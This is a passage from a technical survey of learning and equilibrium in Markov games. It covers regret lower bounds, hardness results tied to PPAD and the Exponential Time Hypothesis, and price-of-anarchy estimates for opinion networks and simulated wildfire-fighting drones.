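In the sum, 0.9 is what player 1 gets after switching to R, and 0 is what player 2 gets when player 1 stays at L. Applying the stage inequality in the state after R would require both players' rewards in that state, which are 0.9 and 100. The sum does not include the 100 because player 2 cannot move the game to that state alone. The proof therefore fails at the step that replaces the values after one player's switch with stage rewards in a common state.

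One can also treat L and R as player 1's own state, which gives the game separate dynamics. The condition in *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* compares states as well as actions, so it reflects the harm. Here it requires 100.9λ ≤ 0.9 + μ, so the bound (1 + μ)/λ is always above 100.9. A state that several players jointly control cannot be treated this way.

If both players received the total reward, player 1 would choose R and the problem would disappear. Shared rewards do not help with the earlier machine that starts only when two agents press together, because never pressing is still an equilibrium with an infinite price of anarchy. A general condition would have to limit both the harm one player can do to others by choosing the state and the loss when no player can reach a good state alone.

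Proving that learners converge to equilibrium solves neither problem. *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry, 2024) shows that every finite Markov game has a near-potential function. This function is like the earlier α-potential, except that the allowed error is κ times the size of the policy change. The paper's learners see only the state and their own rewards, and they approach a set of approximate equilibria whose error depends on κ.

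This gives little information unless κ is small. A function that is zero everywhere qualifies in every game, with κ = r/(1 − γ)², where r is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.95, this κ is 400r, although no player's value can exceed 20r. In the L/R game κ is 0, which is the best case for the theory, but the equilibrium still has a ratio of 100.9.

### A benchmark that memorises the past

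Learning is the other obstacle, because a learner may have to compete with every history-dependent policy, and the number of these policies is doubly exponential in the episode's length.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) illustrates the effect of such a benchmark in a game with one state, two actions per player and H steps. The learner earns 1 if its last action matches the opponent's, and nothing otherwise. Before each episode, the opponent draws a random string of H bits and plays it. The last bit is independent of the earlier ones, so every learner wins half the time on average.

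In hindsight, a history-dependent policy can do much better than the learner by memorising which last bit followed each opening. With H = 21 there are about a million possible openings, so hardly any occurs twice in 1,000 episodes, and the memorising policy would have earned almost 1,000 while the learner earned about 500. After 100 million episodes, each opening has occurred about 95 times, and the best policy in hindsight would still have earned about 0.04 more per episode than the learner.

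In general, the regret after K episodes is at least of order min{K, 2ᴴ}. This holds even if the opponent reveals its string after each episode, and however much computing power the learner has.

The result partly reflects a flaw in the benchmark, because nobody could have predicted the last bits and so the learner missed no reward it could have earned. A Markov policy in this game sees only the step number, so it can't memorise openings. The best Markov policy in hindsight always plays the more common last bit and earns about 513 in 1,000 episodes.

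Low regret against Markov policies is not always achievable either. Suppose the opponent has a secret code of 20 bits and gives the learner a reward of 1 at step 21 only if the learner's first 20 actions matched the code. A Markov policy that enters the code gets this reward in every episode. A learner who sees only the opponent's actions has to guess among about a million codes.

Liu and colleagues prove such an exponential bound for a game of constant size in which the opponent keeps using one unknown history-dependent policy, and a similar bound for an opponent who chooses at random from only H Markov policies. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, their algorithm can achieve regret against Markov policies that grows like √K. But the algorithm treats every Markov policy as a separate action, which is feasible only in very small games.

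### Why low regret can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium

These opponents do not try to learn. Foster and colleagues, in their work on the hardness of independent learning, ask whether players who all use a suitable algorithm could do better. Their regret is against history-dependent policies, and they prove three theorems:

- In two-player games, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence of Markov policies that gives both players low regret, if PPAD ≠ P.
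- In three-player games, the same is true even if the players' own policies may depend on history, if PPAD ⊄ RP.
- If the game is unknown and has m players, any algorithm needs a number of queries to the game that is exponential in m.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, including finding a Nash equilibrium. The first assumption means that no deterministic algorithm solves all of these problems in polynomial time, and the second means that no randomised algorithm does. In all three theorems, the players randomise independently within each episode. The theorems hold even if a central computer chooses everyone's policies, so letting the players communicate would not remove the difficulty.

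As in a normal-form game, low regret over T episodes yields an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Foster and colleagues call this CCE sparse because it mixes only T joint policies, and players act independently within each one. They show that finding a sparse CCE can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose each episode consists of ten steps of the earlier rock-paper-scissors game, in which a tie gives each player −6. The players repeat one of the six outcomes without a tie throughout each episode, and use all six equally often over time. Each player averages 0, while any fixed action would average −2 per step. But a player who plays rock first, observes the opponent's action and then plays the winning reply for the remaining nine steps would earn −2 + 9 = 7 per episode on average. The players therefore have no regret against fixed actions but large regret against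 policies with memory.

The proof by Foster and colleagues starts with any two-player game with n actions each and builds a Markov game that repeats it n times. The state records the players' recent actions. Suppose an algorithm has found T joint Markov policies with low regret. A player who knows these policies but not which one is in use can give more weight to those that have predicted the opponent's actions well. This method is exponential weights with logarithmic loss, and its total loss exceeds that of the correct policy by at most ln T on average.

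With a million policies, ln T is about 14, so the excess loss over 1,000 steps is about 0.014 per step. The predicted probability of any set of actions is off by at most about 0.08 on average. The player can therefore play almost a best response for most of the episode. If none of the joint strategies were close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, at least one player could gain a lot this way and would have high regret.

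So at least one of the joint strategies must be close to a Nash equilibrium. An algorithm can find that strategy by checking every policy, step and state. A fast way to achieve low regret would give a fast way to find Nash equilibria.

This argument is not enough if the players' policies can react to history, because players could then punish anyone who starts exploiting them, as in the folk theorem. Foster and colleagues therefore add a third player, a "kibitzer", who recommends an action to one of the other two. The kibitzer gains whatever that player would gain by following the advice, and that player loses the same amount. The other two cannot punish the kibitzer effectively, because some recommendation always has an expected gain of at least zero. If the kibitzer cannot gain, the other two must often be close to a Nash equilibrium.

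It remains open whether the problem is also hard for two players with history-dependent policies. An efficient algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated two-player games.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. OpenAI's models refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Most of the results above do not depend on it:

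| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues: two players, Markov policies | PPAD ≠ P |
| Foster and colleagues: three players, history-dependent policies | PPAD ⊄ RP |
| Foster and colleagues: many players, unknown game | None |
| Foster and colleagues: stronger two-player result, with constant regret per episode | Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD |
| Liu and colleagues: memorised strings and hidden policies | None |
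| Liu and colleagues: no efficient algorithm for low Markov regret | NP ⊄ BPP |

The last result holds even if the learner knows the game and the opponent reveals each policy, chosen from a small known set. It assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems in polynomial time. The refutation does not contradict this assumption or the two basic assumptions about PPAD, because an algorithm for 3-SAT can be faster than exponential and still far slower than polynomial.

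The Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD is a separate assumption about how long PPAD problems take to solve. One can rewrite these problems as 3-SAT formulas, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT may solve them faster too. The stronger two-player result is therefore less secure than before, but the main theorems do not need it.

### What learners can still achieve

Efficient algorithms can find a CCE of a Markov game if the CCE doesn't have to be sparse. One is V-learning, which several groups developed in 2021. The players first learn independently for K episodes, using a different Markov policy in each, and then build a CCE from the records of those episodes.

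To play it, the players choose a past episode at random. At each step, they randomly pick an earlier visit to the current state and act as they did then. Shared random numbers ensure they all pick the same visit.

The resulting mixture can be enormous. Foster and colleagues express it with at most K^(KHS+1) joint policies, where S is the number of states. For K = 1,000, H = 10 and S = 10, this bound is 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰³. A player cannot work out in a ten-step episode which of so many policies is in use, so the argument from sparse CCEs to Nash equilibria does not apply.

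With shared random numbers, players can also achieve low regret against history-dependent policies. They learn during the first T^(2/3) of T episodes and then play the CCE. Their regret is of order T^(2/3), so halving the average regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes. The first theorem of Foster and colleagues implies that, without shared random numbers, V-learning's first phase cannot guarantee low regret against such policies.

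However, independent learners can have low regret relative to Markov policies. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) gives an efficient algorithm that achieves this if every player uses it. The algorithm also keeps swap regret low, even when the swaps differ from state to state.

Erez and colleagues split a player's regret into contributions from each state, weighted by the probability that the alternative policy would have reached that state in that episode. The player does not know these weights because they depend on the other players' policies. But if everyone changes policy slowly, the weights also change slowly, and an algorithm that adapts to recent rewards can keep the weighted regret low. They use a form of optimistic mirror descent that limits how much the policies move in total.

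If players learn the exact long-run value of every action after each episode, their regret is of order T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret then takes about 16 times as many episodes. If they see only the costs they incur, their regret is of order T^(8/9), and halving the average takes about 512 times as many episodes. The second result also requires that the players can reach every state often enough.

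### Which kind of regret a welfare bound needs

A smoothness proof only compares each player's value with what that player would get from their part of the optimal joint policy, so it does not need low regret against every history-dependent policy.

If all players see the state and welfare is the sum of their rewards, a planner who controls everyone can find the optimum by working backwards from the last step and choosing one best joint action for each state and step. The resulting policy is deterministic and Markov, so every player can follow their own part without memory or shared random numbers. Parikh, Nigam and colleagues, in *Context-Aware Inefficiency of Self-Interested Agents in UAV Wildfire Fighting*, also define the optimum as the best policy for agents who share one social reward.

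Because the optimum is Markov, low regret against Markov policies is enough for the earlier value-smoothness bound of (1 + β)/α. The algorithm of Erez and colleagues achieves this, so the theorems of Foster and colleagues do not rule out reaching the bound efficiently. The larger obstacle is the lack of a value-smoothness inequality for general-sum Markov games.

The L/R game confirms this. Player 1 makes one decision, which is easy to learn, and history-dependent policies offer no advantage. Yet all players can have zero regret while welfare is less than 1% of the optimum.

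The learners' guarantee is still weaker than in a normal-form game, where each player can choose their own no-regret algorithm. The guarantee of Erez et al. requires all players to use the same algorithm, and the secret-code example shows why some restriction on the other players is necessary. The inequality must also hold for every joint policy the learners might use, so checking it only for Markov policies is not enough if they use history-dependent policies, as V-learning does in its second phase.

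The harder kind of regret could still matter for bounds that smoothness cannot prove. In the earlier example with n jobs on n links, √n jobs can share one link in every round without any job having regret, which is much worse than a Nash equilibrium. Suppose n = 100, each episode repeats the game many times, and jobs keep their links throughout an episode. A job then faces an average load of 1.9. A job that looked at the links after the first step could move to an empty one and face a load of 1 for the rest of the episode.

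Low regret against policies with memory would therefore exclude this outcome, which low regret against fixed sequences of links allows. Excluding it could give a better price of anarchy. But low regret against policies with memory is hard to achieve in general, by the reduction from Nash equilibria.

### Opinions that reshape a network

The July 2026 paper by Chen, Lu and colleagues studies a game with jointly controlled transitions. In each round, every person i expresses an opinion zᵢ, which may differ from their private opinion sᵢ. Each person is linked to K others and has the cost

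Σⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)² + ρK(zᵢ − sᵢ)²,

where j runs over those K people. The first term penalises disagreement with them, and the second penalises misstating one's own view, with ρ setting its importance.

Everyone then draws new links at random. Person i favours people whose expressed opinions are close to sᵢ, giving person j a weight of exp(−b|zⱼ − sᵢ|). With b = 1 and one link per person, someone whose opinion is 0.5 away is about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen as someone 2 away. The opinions people express therefore affect everyone's next set of links.

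Chen and colleagues try to extend the earlier dichotomy for optimistic mirror descent to general-sum Markov games. Their theorem covers optimistic gradient ascent with a step size η of at most order 1/√T. It states that either the players come close to a Nash equilibrium in some round, or their average welfare is at least

α/(1 + β) · V(π*) + ε²/(8η(1 + β)),

where V(π*) is the optimal welfare. This would be a welfare bound if one knew the smoothness constants α and β. But the paper does not define them or compute them for the opinion game, so the smoothness inequality is missing here too.

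Another problem is that the proof obtains the welfare bound only when the players' total regret is at most −ε²T/(8η). This case cannot occur, because the theorem assumes that total regret is never negative.

The theorem's approximate-equilibrium guarantee is also weak. Its error includes a term proportional to ε/η, which does not go to zero however long the players learn, because the theorem requires T to be at least of order 1/ε². This means ε cannot shrink faster than 1/√T, while η must shrink at least that fast. In the original result for normal-form games, η can stay constant, so the error does vanish.

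The paper also models opinions as real numbers, but its theorem assumes a finite set of actions. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence of what a proof would need than as a bound for opinion games.

### Estimating the price one state at a time

Without a general bound, one can try to estimate the price of anarchy in a particular game. Parikh, Nigam and colleagues, who presented a first version of their work in January 2025, calculate a separate price for each starting state s:

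PoA(s) = maxπ W(s, π) / min W(s, π),

where the minimum is over Nash equilibria. In the L/R game, this price is 100.9 in the first state and 1 in each of the others, so it shows where the harmful decision occurs.

An average can hide this information. If episodes started equally often in each of the three states, the average of the three prices would be 34.3, but the ratio of average optimal welfare to average equilibrium welfare would be 1.97.

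Parikh and colleagues apply the idea to two simulated drones that fight a wildfire on a 15 × 15 grid. In the basic scenario, a healthy tree with two burning neighbours catches fire with probability 1 − 0.85² ≈ 0.28 per step. A burning tree burns out with probability 0.1 per step, or 0.8 if a drone above it is dropping retardant. Once burnt out, it can no longer spread the fire.

Each self-interested drone loses 0.5 for every tree that catches fire in its own region and 0.1 for every tree that catches fire elsewhere. The social reward subtracts 0.5 for every tree that catches fire, regardless of region. Parikh and colleagues trained one pair of drones on their individual rewards and another pair on the social reward, using a standard reinforcement learning method for 20 million steps per run. They then simulated 5,000 episodes from each starting position of the fire and divided the self-interested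 pair's average social cost by the cooperative pair's.

The estimated price of anarchy depended on where the fire started. It was high for fires that started between the drones' regions when those regions were small and on the same side of the grid, possibly because each drone concentrated on keeping the fire out of its own region. A fire agency could use an estimate like this to decide when to take over from local operators, which it could not do with a single average.

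The estimates are not upper bounds on the price of anarchy, because training finds at most one equilibrium and others may be worse. An estimate is also too low if the cooperative drones have not found the best policy. Parikh and colleagues assume that the self-interested drones have reached an equilibrium. If those drones have not, they may perform worse than any equilibrium, and the estimate could be too high.
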